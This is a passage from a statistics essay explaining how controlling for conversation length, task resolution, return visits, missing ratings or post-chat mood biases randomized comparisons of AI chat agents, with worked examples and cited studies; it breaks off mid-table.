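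The engaging voice's effect on dependence is less clear. The March estimate of −0.114 would still be about 2.5 standard errors from zero after the correction, so removing minutes from the model may have contributed to the change here. Settling this would require fitting the models with and without minutes to the same 981 rows.

Even the later models contain a post-treatment variable. The researchers measured loneliness and socialising before the trial began, but, as Phang and colleagues note, they took the "initial" scores for dependence and problematic use after participants had spent a week with their assigned chatbot. In the March models, each additional point on this early dependence score was associated with 0.76 additional points at week four. If a voice mode had lowered dependence by 0.1 points in the first week, adjusting for the early score would have removed about 0.08 points from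 its estimated effect at the end. A score from the first day would have avoided the problem, though it would have been awkward to ask people how much they needed a chatbot that many had barely used.

### Heavier users chose to be heavier users

The finding that stayed the same from one version to the next is that participants who spent more minutes using the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whatever their experimental condition. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier, although OpenAI had described the correlations as "not causal".

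OpenAI's description is right, even though the numbers come from a randomised trial. The researchers randomised the mode and the kind of conversation, but not the time people spent, which ranged from an average of about one minute a day to nearly 28. A comparison of heavy users with light ones is therefore as open to other explanations as any survey.

One such explanation is that lonely people talk to chatbots more. Phang and colleagues found that participants who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. The models control for starting scores, which accounts for much of that difference but not for what happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more and felt lonelier by the fourth, which would have produced the same association even if the chatbot had no effect.

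The correlations also do not fit neatly into a simple story of harm. Longer use was associated with a decline in socialising (a correlation of −0.217). Less sociable people used the chatbot more, yet they tended to become slightly more sociable. Phang and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as an explanation, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to average when measured again. They add that such exploratory analyses cannot identify causes.

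Random assignment provides a little indirect evidence about whether longer use makes people lonelier. People assigned to the voice modes used the chatbot for one or two more minutes a day than those assigned to text. If the extra time made people much lonelier, we would expect the voice groups to have ended up lonelier than the text group, unless something else about voice offset the effect. Fang and colleagues detected no such difference. This doesn't show that heavy use is harmless, because the voice modes differed from text in many other ways and the increase was too small to rule out harm from much longer use. A trial that randomly encouraged some people to talk for longer would be a far better test.

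The March version also let the effect of each mode vary with daily minutes of use. The advantages of voice seemed to fade with heavier use, particularly with the neutral voice. For each additional standard deviation of daily use, socialising fell by 0.055 points more with the neutral voice than with text. Again, participants chose how long to spend, so this pattern doesn't show that voice is safe in small amounts. People who spent half an hour a day talking to a deliberately distant voice were probably unusual, and they may have differed from people who typed for half an hour.

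### What a comparison at equal use would need

A reasonable defence of controlling for minutes is that the useful question may be whether ten minutes of voice are better for people than ten minutes of text. A school that already limits pupils to ten minutes a day would want to know this, and would care little that unrestricted pupils would talk longer to a lively voice.

The researchers registered a different question before the trial, however. They asked whether users of the engaging voice would experience different levels of loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use from users of text or the neutral voice. This question concerns the total effect, which includes any harm or benefit from the extra minutes. Fang and colleagues said they examined minutes more closely because use differed between conditions, but for the registered question that difference is a reason to leave minutes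 out of the model.

Researchers would have to assign the minutes as well as the mode to answer the equal-use question by experiment. They could randomly give participants five or fifteen minutes a day with text or voice, have the software close the chat at the limit, and make sure people used their full time. The actual trial set a minimum of five minutes and no maximum, and average use in the text group fell below the minimum. Without assigned minutes, an analyst has to assume that people who chose to talk longer were otherwise comparable with those who stopped sooner, after adjusting for recorded starting scores, age and gender.

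The researchers would also have to decide whether "equal" means equal minutes or equal numbers of messages. Phang and colleagues measured use in minutes because text and voice conversations run at different rates. People may type several questions in one message but ask them one at a time when speaking, so participants with equal minutes may have exchanged quite different numbers of messages. If the researchers had equalised messages instead, the groups would have differed in minutes, and voice might have looked better or worse.

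If the broadband company plans to cap every chat at eight turns, it can run both versions under the cap and compare their ratings. If it plans no cap, it should compare the plain average ratings, because saving turns is part of the new version's effect on customers. It can also report length as a second outcome, so that managers learn that the new version adds 0.6 stars and shortens the average chat by four turns. An analyst who wants length in the model to improve precision can use the length of each customer's chats before the coin toss, which the assigned version could not have affected.

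## Task outcome: adjusting for a result that has other causes

In the conversation-length example, the adjusted estimate was at least easy to interpret, because nothing else affected both the length of a chat and its rating. Task outcome is rarely so simple. Whether the agent resolves a customer's problem depends on the version, but also on how hard the problem is, and customers with hard problems may give fewer stars even when the agent solves them. Resolution is then both a mediator and a collider:

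version → resolution → rating

version → resolution ← task difficulty → rating

Adjusting for whether the task was resolved removes the part of the agent version's effect that runs through resolution, as with length. It also creates an association between version and task difficulty, which the coin toss had prevented, so a better agent can look worse than the one it replaces.

### How conditioning on success undoes randomisation

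The coin toss makes the two versions' customers alike on average, but only if the analyst keeps all of them. The customers whose problems were resolved may differ between versions, because a weak agent resolves mostly easy problems, while a stronger one also resolves hard problems that the weak one would not have resolved.

Suppose the broadband company randomly assigns 1,000 customers to each version, and half of each group have easy problems. If the agent fails, customers with easy problems give 4.0 stars and customers with hard ones give 2.5. Resolving either kind of problem adds 1.0 star. The old version resolves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, and the new version resolves 90% and 60%.

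| Conversations | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, resolved | 5.0 stars (400 conversations) | 5.0 stars (450) | 0 |
| Hard, resolved | 3.5 stars (100) | 3.5 stars (300) | 0 |
| Easy, unresolved | 4.0 stars (100) | 4.0 stars (50) | 0 |
| Hard, unresolved | 2.5 stars (400) | 2.5 stars (200) | 0 |
| All resolved | 4.7 stars (500) | 4.4 stars (750) | −0.3 |
| All unresolved | 2.8 stars (500) | 2.8 stars (250) | 0 |
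| All | 3.75 stars (1,000) | 4.0 stars (1,000) | +0.25 |

The new version resolves 75% of problems instead of 50%, and each resolution adds one star to the rating, so the version's true effect is +0.25 stars. But its average rating is 0.3 stars lower than the old version's among resolved problems, and the same among unresolved ones. Weighting these two differences by the overall shares of resolved and unresolved problems gives 0.625 × (−0.3) + 0.375 × 0 = −0.19. A regression of stars on version and resolution also gives −0.19.

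Hard problems make up 40% of the new version's successes but only 20% of the old version's. A hard problem lowers the rating by 1.5 stars, so the extra 20 percentage points of hard problems lower the new version's average by 0.3 stars.

The regression's other coefficient is also wrong, because it overstates the effect of resolving a problem. Resolving a problem adds 1.0 star, but the regression estimates 1.77, because resolved problems are mostly easy ones whose owners would have been fairly happy anyway. By that estimate, a version that resolves 25 percentage points more problems should raise ratings by 0.44 stars. The new version raises them by only 0.25, and the regression attributes the shortfall of 0.19 to the version itself.

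The adjusted estimate is therefore 0.44 stars below the total effect. Of this difference, 0.25 stars is the effect that runs through resolution. The other 0.19 comes from the association between version and difficulty, and is known as *collider bias*. Elwert and Winship (2014) call it endogenous selection bias in their survey for sociologists. Without this bias, the adjusted estimate would be zero, which is the correct direct effect because the new version helps customers in this example only by solving more problems.

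### Where the bias falls

It may seem odd that the bias appears only among the resolved problems. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive a formula that explains it. They consider two independent causes of a yes-or-no result, which here are the version and the difficulty of the problem. Let h be the share of hard problems among all customers, and let s stand for a success rate. Among resolved problems, the share of hard ones is higher with the new version than with the old by

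h(1 − h) × [s(new, hard) × s(old, easy) − s(new, easy) × s(old, hard)] / [s(new) × s(old)]

With the company's numbers, this is 0.25 × (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.2, which is the 20 percentage points in the table. For unresolved problems, we replace the success rates with failure rates, and the bracket becomes 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.

The bracket is zero whenever the new version multiplies the rate of the outcome by the same factor for easy and hard problems. The new version halves the failure rate on both, from 20% to 10% on easy problems and from 80% to 40% on hard ones, so the mix of problems among its failures doesn't change. Its success rate rises by an eighth on easy problems but triples on hard ones, so hard problems make up a larger share of its successes.

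That balance among the failures is a coincidence. Suppose the new version instead resolved 95% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones. Its true effect would be +0.125 stars, but it would look 0.06 stars worse than the old version among resolved problems and 0.2 stars worse among unresolved ones.

More generally, a corollary in the same paper shows that if one version resolves more problems of both kinds, and both versions fail more often on hard problems, then the better version must have a larger share of hard problems than the other among its successes, its failures or both. When hard problems lower ratings, as they do here, the better version will look worse than it should in at least one of those groups.

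Comparing only the successes can mislead even when two versions have similar success rates. Suppose a new version resolves 60% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones. Both versions then resolve half of all problems and average 3.75 stars. Among resolved problems, though, the new version averages 4.4 stars and the old one 4.7, because 40% of the new version's successes are hard problems. An analyst who checked that the resolution rates matched and then compared only the successes would wrongly report that ratings fell by 0.3 stars.

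### The bias when difficulty is unrecorded

The company could spot the problem in the table because the table lists difficulty. Logs often lack it, and other unrecorded causes of success, such as a customer's technical skill, can do the same damage. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give a formula for this case. Let T be the treatment, x a post-treatment variable with the values 0 and 1, and u an unrecorded cause of both x and the outcome. Then

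adjusted estimate = τ + k × [Pr(x = 0) × D₀ + Pr(x = 1) × D₁]

where

D₀ = E(u | T = 1, x = 0) − E(u | T = 0, x = 0)

D₁ = E(u | T = 1, x = 1) − E(u | T = 0, x = 1)

τ is the effect of the treatment, and k is the effect of u on the outcome. D₀ and D₁ measure how much the treated and untreated groups differ in u among cases with the same x.

Montgomery and colleagues assume for simplicity that x has no effect of its own on the outcome. In the company's case, resolution does affect ratings, so τ has to be the direct effect, which is zero. With u = 1 for a hard problem, k is −1.5, and the formula gives 0 − 1.5 × (0.375 × 0 + 0.625 × 0.2) = −0.19, as before.

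An analyst who has no record of u cannot calculate k, D₀ or D₁, and so cannot subtract the bias. The analyst also cannot assume that the bias is small or guess its direction. Montgomery and colleagues show that the bias can take any size and either sign, depending on how strongly the unrecorded cause affects the outcome.

### A judge and a presidential endorsement

Montgomery and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how large the distortion can be with real people. In April 2017 they recruited 1,234 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw a picture and short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her among 11 judges he might nominate to the US Supreme Court. All participants then rated how likely they would be to vote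 to keep her in office on a four-point scale.

About 59% of the participants were Democrats or leaned that way, and the endorsement lowered support for Judge Eid by 0.214 points. The researchers then imagined a reviewer who suspects that the endorsement works by changing how conservative Eid seems. To satisfy this reviewer, an author might control for ideological distance, the gap between where participants placed themselves and where they placed Eid on a seven-point scale. Participants placed themselves before reading the biography and placed Eid afterwards.

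| Analysis | Participants | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1,182 | −0.214 | −0.301 to −0.127 |
| Controlling for ideological distance | 1,178 | −0.057 | −0.138 to +0.024 |
| Only participants within one point of Eid | 504 | +0.257 | +0.132 to +0.382 |
| Only participants further away | 674 | −0.460 | −0.567 to −0.353 |

Adding the control removes most of the effect, and the rest is no longer statistically significant. Splitting the sample produces two highly significant effects of opposite sign.

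The positive estimate comes from comparing fairly conservative people who had read about Trump's interest with more centrist people who had not. The endorsement made Eid seem about a point more conservative, moving her average placement from 3.8 to 4.8. The participants who felt close to her averaged 4.6 on the scale with the endorsement, but without it they were mostly near the centre, averaging 3.7.

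The endorsement may really have pleased conservatives, but to find out, a researcher should split participants by the ideology they reported at the start, which the endorsement could not have changed. Montgomery and colleagues also warn that −0.057 is a biased estimate of the endorsement's direct effect, meaning its effect apart from any change in Eid's perceived ideology. It is biased for the same reason that −0.19 is a biased estimate of the direct effect of the company's new version.

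Dropping cases can cause similar bias. Montgomery and colleagues reanalysed a 2015 laboratory study by Eric Dickson, Sanford Gordon and Gregory Huber in which participants contributed to a common pot and one of them, the "authority", could penalise those who contributed nothing. The study tested whether others supported the authority less when its pay came from the penalties. The original analysis left out cases in which the authority had targeted someone who had contributed, although the pay scheme could itself influence whom the authority targeted. When players could see who had contributed, the estimated effect of the pay scheme was −0.66 without those cases and −1.06 with them. An analyst who discards conversations in which the agent crashed or gave up takes the same risk, because one version of the agent may crash more often than the other.

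Researchers who run experiments often make these mistakes. Montgomery and colleagues examined all 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 and found that 35 (46.7%) conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. Sixteen controlled for such a variable, 11 dropped or selected cases based on one, and eight did both. In nine studies, the article's own results showed that the treatment had affected the variable. These counts don't measure how many conclusions changed as a result. The mistake is probably even easier to make when analyzing agent ratings, because the order of events is usually clear in an experiment but often unclear in an interaction log.

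### Why task outcome looks like a good control

An analyst may choose controls by how well they predict ratings, and task outcome is likely to be the best predictor. In the study of the cooking and home-repair assistant, Ferreira and colleagues correlated 39 features of the rated conversations with users' star ratings. Task progression had the strongest correlation, at 0.26, followed by starting and completing a task at 0.24. Users who completed a task gave 4.17 stars on average, those who started one gave 3.84, and those who never started gave 3.05.

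Ferreira and colleagues were describing one assistant and did not use progress to adjust a comparison between versions. Such an adjustment would have both problems. The assistant affects progress, for instance by finding or failing to find a recipe that fits the request. The user also affects it, because they may want to make dinner or may only be trying out a new gadget. Ferreira and colleagues warn that unmeasured factors such as motivation and the relevance of the task may explain the correlations.

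A version that persuaded more casual users to begin a recipe would add less enthusiastic people to the group that started one. Its average rating in that group could then fall even if the version made every user in the group happier. An analyst can't tell from the correlation of 0.26 whether this is happening, because a confounder, a mediator and a collider can all predict ratings equally well.

A correlation between task success and user ratings also does not show that success causes higher ratings. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 transcripts of customer-service agents dealing with simulated customers, then compared the ratings with automated checks of whether the agent had done what the customer needed, such as changing the right booking. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that raters found satisfying and in 57.3% of all 150,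 so rater satisfaction was not evidence of success in this sample.

Unlike these raters, real customers have their own bookings at stake and will eventually notice if a refund never arrives. But they often rate the chat as soon as it ends, when they may not yet know whether their problem has been resolved. So in some services, resolving a problem may raise the rating by much less than the full star assumed in the table.

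Resolution would still be an unsafe control if resolving a problem added nothing to the rating and everything else in the example stayed the same. The new version's true effect would then be zero, because it changes ratings only by resolving more problems. Its resolved conversations would still average 0.3 stars less than the old version's, since they would still include more hard problems, and the adjusted estimate would still be −0.19, falsely indicating harm.

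### Should a fair comparison hold success equal?

A manager might object that the raw comparison is unfair because an agent that solved more problems will have higher ratings. On this view, the company should compare conversations that ended equally well to learn which agent customers prefer to deal with.

The coin toss has already dealt with the part of this worry that is about luck. Each version received 500 hard problems, so neither had an easier job. The new version solved 300 of its problems and the old version solved 100. This difference is due to the agent, and it is what the company is trying to measure.

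The rest of the objection raises a reasonable question, but comparing successes with successes does not answer it. If the new version can resolve every problem that the old one can, then 500 of its 750 successes are problems that either version would have resolved, and those customers give 4.7 stars on average with both versions. The new version looks worse among successes because it also helped 250 customers whom the old version could not have helped. They give 3.8 stars on average, which lowers the new version's average to 4.4, but they would have given 2.8 with the old version.

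To hold success equal properly, the company would have to compare the two versions among the 500 customers both could help. It can't identify those customers from the log, because each customer dealt with only one version.

Researchers who test agents on benchmarks can limit a comparison to tasks that every agent solved, since every agent attempts every task. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured how much more a model costs when users set it to reason harder, comparing costs only on tasks that the model had solved at every effort setting. On one set of software tasks, the average cost for GPT-5.6-sol rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased. Harder tasks cannot explain the increase, because the tasks were the same at each setting. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) likewise compared the token use of eight models on 230 tasks that all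 of them had solved.

If each agent were compared on its own successes instead, the bias would return. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that newer models usually solve harder tasks when they have a large token budget. An average over each model's own successes would count those long, difficult runs against the newer model but leave out the older model's failures on the same tasks. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) warns of survivorship bias for this reason and also reports the efficiency of failed runs.

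Even the sound version of the comparison covers only the tasks that every setting solves, which are mostly the easy ones, so Sun and colleagues' cost figures do not show what extra effort is worth on a task that the agent fails at low effort. For the broadband company, a comparison limited to problems that both versions can resolve would find no difference and would leave out the 250 customers who gained the most.

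The manager could instead ask the analyst to adjust for both difficulty and resolution. This works in the example, where the first four rows of the table correctly show a direct effect of zero, but it depends on knowing how hard each problem was. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 software tasks and found that the usual signs of difficulty can be misleading. Twelve tasks that none of the agents solved needed changes of ten lines or fewer in a single file, and human annotators had judged that each would take under an hour.

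## Follow-up behaviour: counting only users who stay, return or rate

Analysts also condition on a consequence of the agent when they keep only conversations that lasted ten turns, or only customers who left a rating, because the remaining cases share a value of a post-treatment variable. This happens even if the variable is not in a regression. In the resolution example, discarding the unresolved conversations gave an estimate of −0.3 stars, even further from the truth than the −0.19 from controlling for resolution.

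Analysts often drop customers without deciding to. A mean rating, for example, leaves out every customer who gave no rating.

### Conversations that reach a given turn

To see how well its two versions handle long conversations, the broadband company may compare ratings only among conversations that reach turn 10. Suppose for now that every customer leaves a rating, that each version gets 1,000 customers by coin toss, and that the new version raises each customer's rating by 0.2 stars.

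| Conversations | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 4.2 stars (500 conversations) | 4.4 stars (500) | +0.2 |
| Hard problems | 3.0 stars (500) | 3.2 stars (500) | +0.2 |
| All | 3.6 stars (1,000) | 3.8 stars (1,000) | +0.2 |
| Only those that reach turn 10 | 3.6 stars (1,000) | 3.4 stars (600) | −0.2 |

The old version is slow, and all its conversations reach turn 10. The new version solves 400 of its easy problems before then, so comparing only conversations that reach turn 10 leaves out its quickest successes and makes it appear to lower ratings.

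Satisfied users seem to leave early. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, because users often end a conversation once they have what they wanted. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) scored the tone of developers' messages to a coding assistant at Google. Negative conversations lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. The score requires a message that reacts to an earlier reply, so the third of conversations in which the user wrote only once could not be scored. This matters little for finding examples of frustration, as the researchers aimed to do, but a company that used the score to compare two agents would leave out every user who got a complete answer at the first attempt.

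Other users leave because they have given up. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised tests of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In rated sessions, users sent an average of 13.5 messages when the agent ran on GPT-5 and 19.2 when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4. They also rated GPT-5 lower, and the researchers concluded that users had abandoned it sooner.

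Conversations can get shorter when service improves. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned customers of a referral programme to a scripted support bot or a new AI agent. The agent cut the average conversation from 15.1 messages to 7.9, and the share of conversations that closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. An analyst therefore can't tell from length alone whether the customers who left before turn 10 were the happiest or the unhappiest.

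The same filter causes no bias if the company randomises the reply at turn 10, because the customers had already reached that turn before the randomisation. The result then applies only to the kind of customer who reaches turn 10.

### Customers who come back

Suppose the company surveys only customers who use the chat again the following month. The old version leaves 300 of its 1,000 customers unhappy, and the new version, which is worse, leaves 400 of its 1,000 unhappy. Unhappy customers would give 2 stars and the others 4, so the true averages are 3.4 and 3.2. All the happy customers return to the chat, but only 200 of the old version's unhappy customers and 50 of the new version's do. The rest phone instead. Among customers who return, the old version averages 3.56 and the new one 3.85, because the new version drove away 350 unhappy customers and the old version only 100.

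There is weak evidence that this happens. Nam and colleagues found that developers who stopped using the Google assistant had written more negative messages in the preceding weeks than those who continued. The correlation between tone and returning was only 0.15, and many other things could explain it.

In customer support, people may return for the opposite reason, that their problem hasn't been solved. In the trial by Stoianov and colleagues, the share of conversations followed by another contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% with the old bot to 28.9% with the new agent. Comparing only repeat customers would leave out many people the agent had helped.

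A rule that keeps only "active users" creates the same problem if it counts activity after random assignment. Nam and colleagues sampled from developers who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks, which is reasonable for describing a single tool. But in a comparison of two versions, the version could affect who passes that threshold. The company can instead define active users by their activity before the trial.

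### The few who rate

Users rated about 2% of conversations at Google and about 5% of sessions on OpenHands, even though the OpenHands interface shows a star-rating prompt each time the agent finishes a piece of work. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) reports ratings for 537 of 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods firm, or 6%.

It's less clear how raters differ from other users. Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features, and the only sizeable difference was that users who rated had sent more messages. The users' tone and the agent's failures were similar in both groups. The interface may explain part of the difference, because it asks for more ratings when a user gives the agent more pieces of work. An agent that finishes the job at the first attempt would then collect fewer ratings.

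Hong and Potteiger found a larger gap. They had GPT-4.1 read every transcript and predict the customer's satisfaction on a five-point scale. The predictions averaged 3.62 for customers who had rated and 2.91 for those who had not. They could check the predictions only for customers who had rated, and the correlation with their actual ratings was 0.65. They acknowledge that part of the gap may come from the model behaving differently on the other transcripts. They also work for the company whose platform produced the predictions. Customers who did not rate were probably less satisfied at this firm, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and the OpenHands data suggest that the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

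If raters differ from other customers, the average rating misstates how satisfied customers are. Comparing the average ratings of two versions is biased when the version also changes who rates. That may have happened in the support trial, where customers rated 10.1% of conversations with the old bot and 8.8% with the new agent. With more than 17,000 conversations on each side, that difference is about four standard errors if we treat conversations as independent. The mean rating fell from 4.45 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. Expert reviewers found mistakes in 25.9% of the old bot's conversations and 9.3% of the new agent's. We can't tell from the ratings whether customers liked the new agent no better despite its fewer mistakes, or whether it helped people who then left without rating.

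More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would predicting the missing ratings from the log. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings and used its predictions for unrated sessions alongside the real ratings, which narrowed their confidence intervals by about 40%. They say the method corrects the model's errors only if rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the narrower interval may be centred on the wrong number.

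Researchers in other fields often ignore the problem. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviewed 421 studies that used software to analyse students' evaluations of teaching. Only 22 discussed bias from students who did not respond. Of the 90 that explained how they handled missing or incomplete evaluations, 68 mainly deleted them.

### Officials who did not reply

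Political scientists have studied a simple version of this problem. In an experiment published in 2015, Ariel White, Noah Nathan and Julie Faller emailed American election officials to ask what a person needs in order to vote. They signed each email with a randomly chosen Latino or non-Latino white name. Officials answered 70.5% of the emails with white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were.

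The first comparison includes every official, but the second includes only those who reply, and Coppock (2018) points out in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* that the name affects who replies. Some officials may answer a white name and ignore a Latino one. If these officials also write curt emails, they lower the average friendliness of replies to white names but don't affect the average for Latino names. The comparison of replies then understates the discrimination.

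Among the officials who replied, the difference in how often replies to Latino names were friendly was −3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −7.5 to +0.5). Coppock then counted a missing reply as "not friendly", so that every official had an outcome, and the difference grew to −6.1 points (interval −9.5 to −2.7). Coppock also found that 7 of 20 such experiments on legislators and 9 of 29 on employers had wrongly analysed only those who responded.

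### Groups that the agent cannot change

A fair comparison needs groups that the treatment does not alter. Coppock sorts officials by whether they would reply to a sender with each kind of name. Such groups are called *principal strata*, and the people in each one share the same pattern of responses across the treatments. The company's ratings have four principal strata.

| | Would rate the new version | Would not rate the new version |
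|---|---|---|
| **Would rate the old version** | Always-raters | Old-only raters |
| **Would not rate the old version** | New-only raters | Never-raters |

The coin toss decides which version customers get but not which cell of the table they belong to. Within a cell, comparing the versions is therefore as fair as comparing them across all customers. Only always-raters would leave stars under both versions, so the effect on recorded ratings is defined only for them:

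effect among always-raters = E[Y(new) − Y(old) | would rate both]

The log does not identify the always-raters, because each customer dealt with only one version.

### Trimming the ratings

The company can still work out a range for this effect. Suppose each version gets 1,000 customers. The old version receives 200 ratings (100 fives, 60 threes and 40 ones), which average 3.60 stars. The new version receives 160 ratings (80 fives, 60 threes and 20 ones), which average 3.75, so it seems to be 0.15 stars better.

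We now assume that anyone who would rate the new version would also rate the old one, so there are no new-only raters. Statisticians call this assumption *monotonicity*. It makes all 160 people who rated the new version always-raters. Because versions were assigned by coin flip, the old version's 200 raters should also include about 160 always-raters. The other 40 are old-only raters, but we don't know which 40, so we try the two extremes.

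| Old ratings kept | Fives | Threes | Ones | Old average | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 3.60 | +0.15 |
| Without the 40 lowest | 100 | 60 | 0 | 4.25 | −0.50 |
| Without the 40 highest | 60 | 60 | 40 | 3.25 | +0.50 |

The effect among always-raters lies between −0.50 and +0.50 stars, before allowing for chance. A four-percentage-point gap in the response rate is enough to leave even the effect's sign unknown. The method is usually credited to Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin, who published it in 2003, and to the economist David Lee, who published a version in 2009.

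The published figures from the support trial allow a similar calculation. Among raters, 18.8% rated the old bot negatively and 20.4% rated the new agent negatively. Under monotonicity, about 13% of the old bot's raters were old-only raters. The share of always-raters who rated the old bot negatively is 21.6% if none of the old-only raters did so, and 6.8% if all of them did. The new agent's effect on negative ratings among always-raters is therefore between a fall of 1.2 percentage points and a rise of 13.6.

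Trimming can give a clear answer when the effect is large. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment in which the treatment changed how many people handed in their work. For one task, the estimated effect was −4.96, with bounds from −7.01 to −3.34, so the treatment was harmful even in the most favourable case. For another, the estimate was +0.77, but the bounds included zero, running from −1.58 to +1.90.

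### Testing the assumption

These bounds depend heavily on monotonicity. Without assuming it, Coppock's bounds for the friendliness of emails ran from −66 to +65 percentage points. At least 35.3% of officials must be willing to answer both kinds of name, since the two reply rates, 70.5% and 64.8%, add up to 135.3%. Beyond that minimum, the data don't show which officials they are.

The company's position is worse because its response rates are only 20% and 16%, so the two groups of raters need not overlap. Without monotonicity, the always-raters could be just 20 of every 1,000 customers, and all 20 might give the old version five stars and the new version one star, or the reverse. The bounds would run from −4 to +4, the widest range possible on a five-star scale.

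Monotonicity is doubtful for star ratings because people may ignore the request for a rating after a dull exchange but respond after an excellent or infuriating one. If the new version is excellent or infuriating more often, some customers who would not have rated the old version will rate the new one.

The company can't prove the assumption, but it can look for evidence against it. If there are no new-only raters, the new version can't have a higher response rate, except by chance, in any group of customers defined before the coin toss, such as those who had used the chat before the trial.

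| Customer | Rated the old version | Rated the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Had used the chat before | 140 of 500 (28%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |
| Newcomer | 60 of 500 (12%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| All | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

Newcomers rate the new version more often than the old one, by 2.7 standard errors. Some of them must be new-only raters, so monotonicity is false for customers as a whole and the bounds of ±0.50 are no longer justified. The company could instead assume monotonicity within each group, so that the version affects whether people rate in the same direction for everyone in that group. It would then trim the old version's ratings among experienced users and the new version's among newcomers. Finding no reversal in any group would have only mildly supported monotonicity for all customers, since old-only and new-only raters can coexist within any group.

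### Outcomes for every customer

An outcome that exists for every randomly assigned customer is usually better. The company can record whether each customer needed a human, made contact again within two days or cancelled the contract within three months. Stoianov and colleagues measured the first two. They tracked repeat contacts because, they warn, a closed conversation is not necessarily a solved problem. Their expert reviewers read conversations drawn at random from each group, regardless of outcome, so customers who said nothing about their satisfaction still counted.

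The company could also copy Coppock and count everyone who leaves no rating as "did not give five stars". The share of customers who give five stars is then 10% for the old version and 8% for the new one, but the share who give one star also falls, from 4% to 2%. Both drops are sound estimates of total effects, and both occur partly because fewer people rate the new version. An official who sends no email has certainly not sent a friendly one, but a customer who leaves no rating may still be happy.

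Sometimes the company will still want to know about a group that the agent helps to define, such as customers who would reach turn 10 with the new version. Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025), in *Post-treatment problems*, show how to reason about such a group when the outcome is known for everyone. The total effect is an average over the group and everyone else:

total effect = share in group × effect in group + share outside × effect outside

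Suppose the new version lowers repeat contacts by 3 percentage points overall, and 60% of its conversations reach turn 10. If the analyst can argue that it lowers repeat contacts among the other 40% of customers by between 0 and 4.5 points, the reduction among the 60% must be between 2 and 5 points. This range is only as reliable as that argument, but readers can see what it assumes and substitute their own figures.

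### Asking the silent customers

To learn how satisfied all its customers are, the company has to ask people who would not normally answer. It can choose a random sample of customers when it assigns the versions and send each person the same request a day after their first message, whether or not the chat has ended. If the request appears only when the agent closes a conversation, the agent affects who receives it.

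Random requests don't make people reply, so the company also needs to follow up a random sample of those who stay silent, by phone or with a small payment. In the earlier example, 200 of the old version's customers gave 3.60 stars on average and 160 of the new version's gave 3.75. Suppose the follow-up finds that the silent customers would have given 3.2 and 3.0. The averages for all customers are then

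old version: 0.20 × 3.60 + 0.80 × 3.2 = 3.28 stars

new version: 0.16 × 3.75 + 0.84 × 3.0 = 3.12 stars

The new version is 0.16 stars worse, although volunteers had rated it 0.15 stars better. The follow-up sample must be fairly large to detect such a difference, because with 100 silent customers per version and typical variation in ratings, the standard error would be nearly 0.2 stars.

Persistent follow-up with silent customers also narrows the range of possible effects. If the company knows nothing about these customers, the effect on all customers could be anywhere from −3.28 to +3.28 stars, a range of 6.6 stars. If four-fifths of the people in the follow-up answer, the range shrinks to 1.3 stars, even with no assumptions about the rest.

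Recruiting a panel in advance can produce high response rates. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports that 11 participants in a trial of an AI agent for genetic analysis had 111 conversations and returned 96 feedback forms. But people who agree to give that much feedback may be unusual. In a survey about chatbots, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 81.4% of those who finished the questionnaire used chatbots daily, compared with 28.7% of those who stopped partway. If the company assigns versions by coin toss within the panel and gets ratings from nearly every member, the comparison is fair for the panel, but occasional customers might respond differently to the new version.

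## User mood: background traits measured after the conversation

Crolic and colleagues found that customers who arrive angry give fewer stars even when the agent does nothing wrong. Mood on arrival is therefore a good covariate. But a questionnaire sent after the chat records the customer's mood on leaving, which the agent helped create.

### Customers who leave in the same mood

Suppose the broadband company scores mood from 1 (furious) to 5 (delighted) and randomly assigns 1,000 customers to each version. In each group, 300 customers arrive with a mood of 2, 400 with a 3 and 300 with a 4. The old version doesn't change anyone's mood. The new version is curt and lowers everyone's mood by one point. In the first case, ratings depend on mood at the end of the conversation, and each extra point adds 0.8 stars.

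| Mood at the end | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
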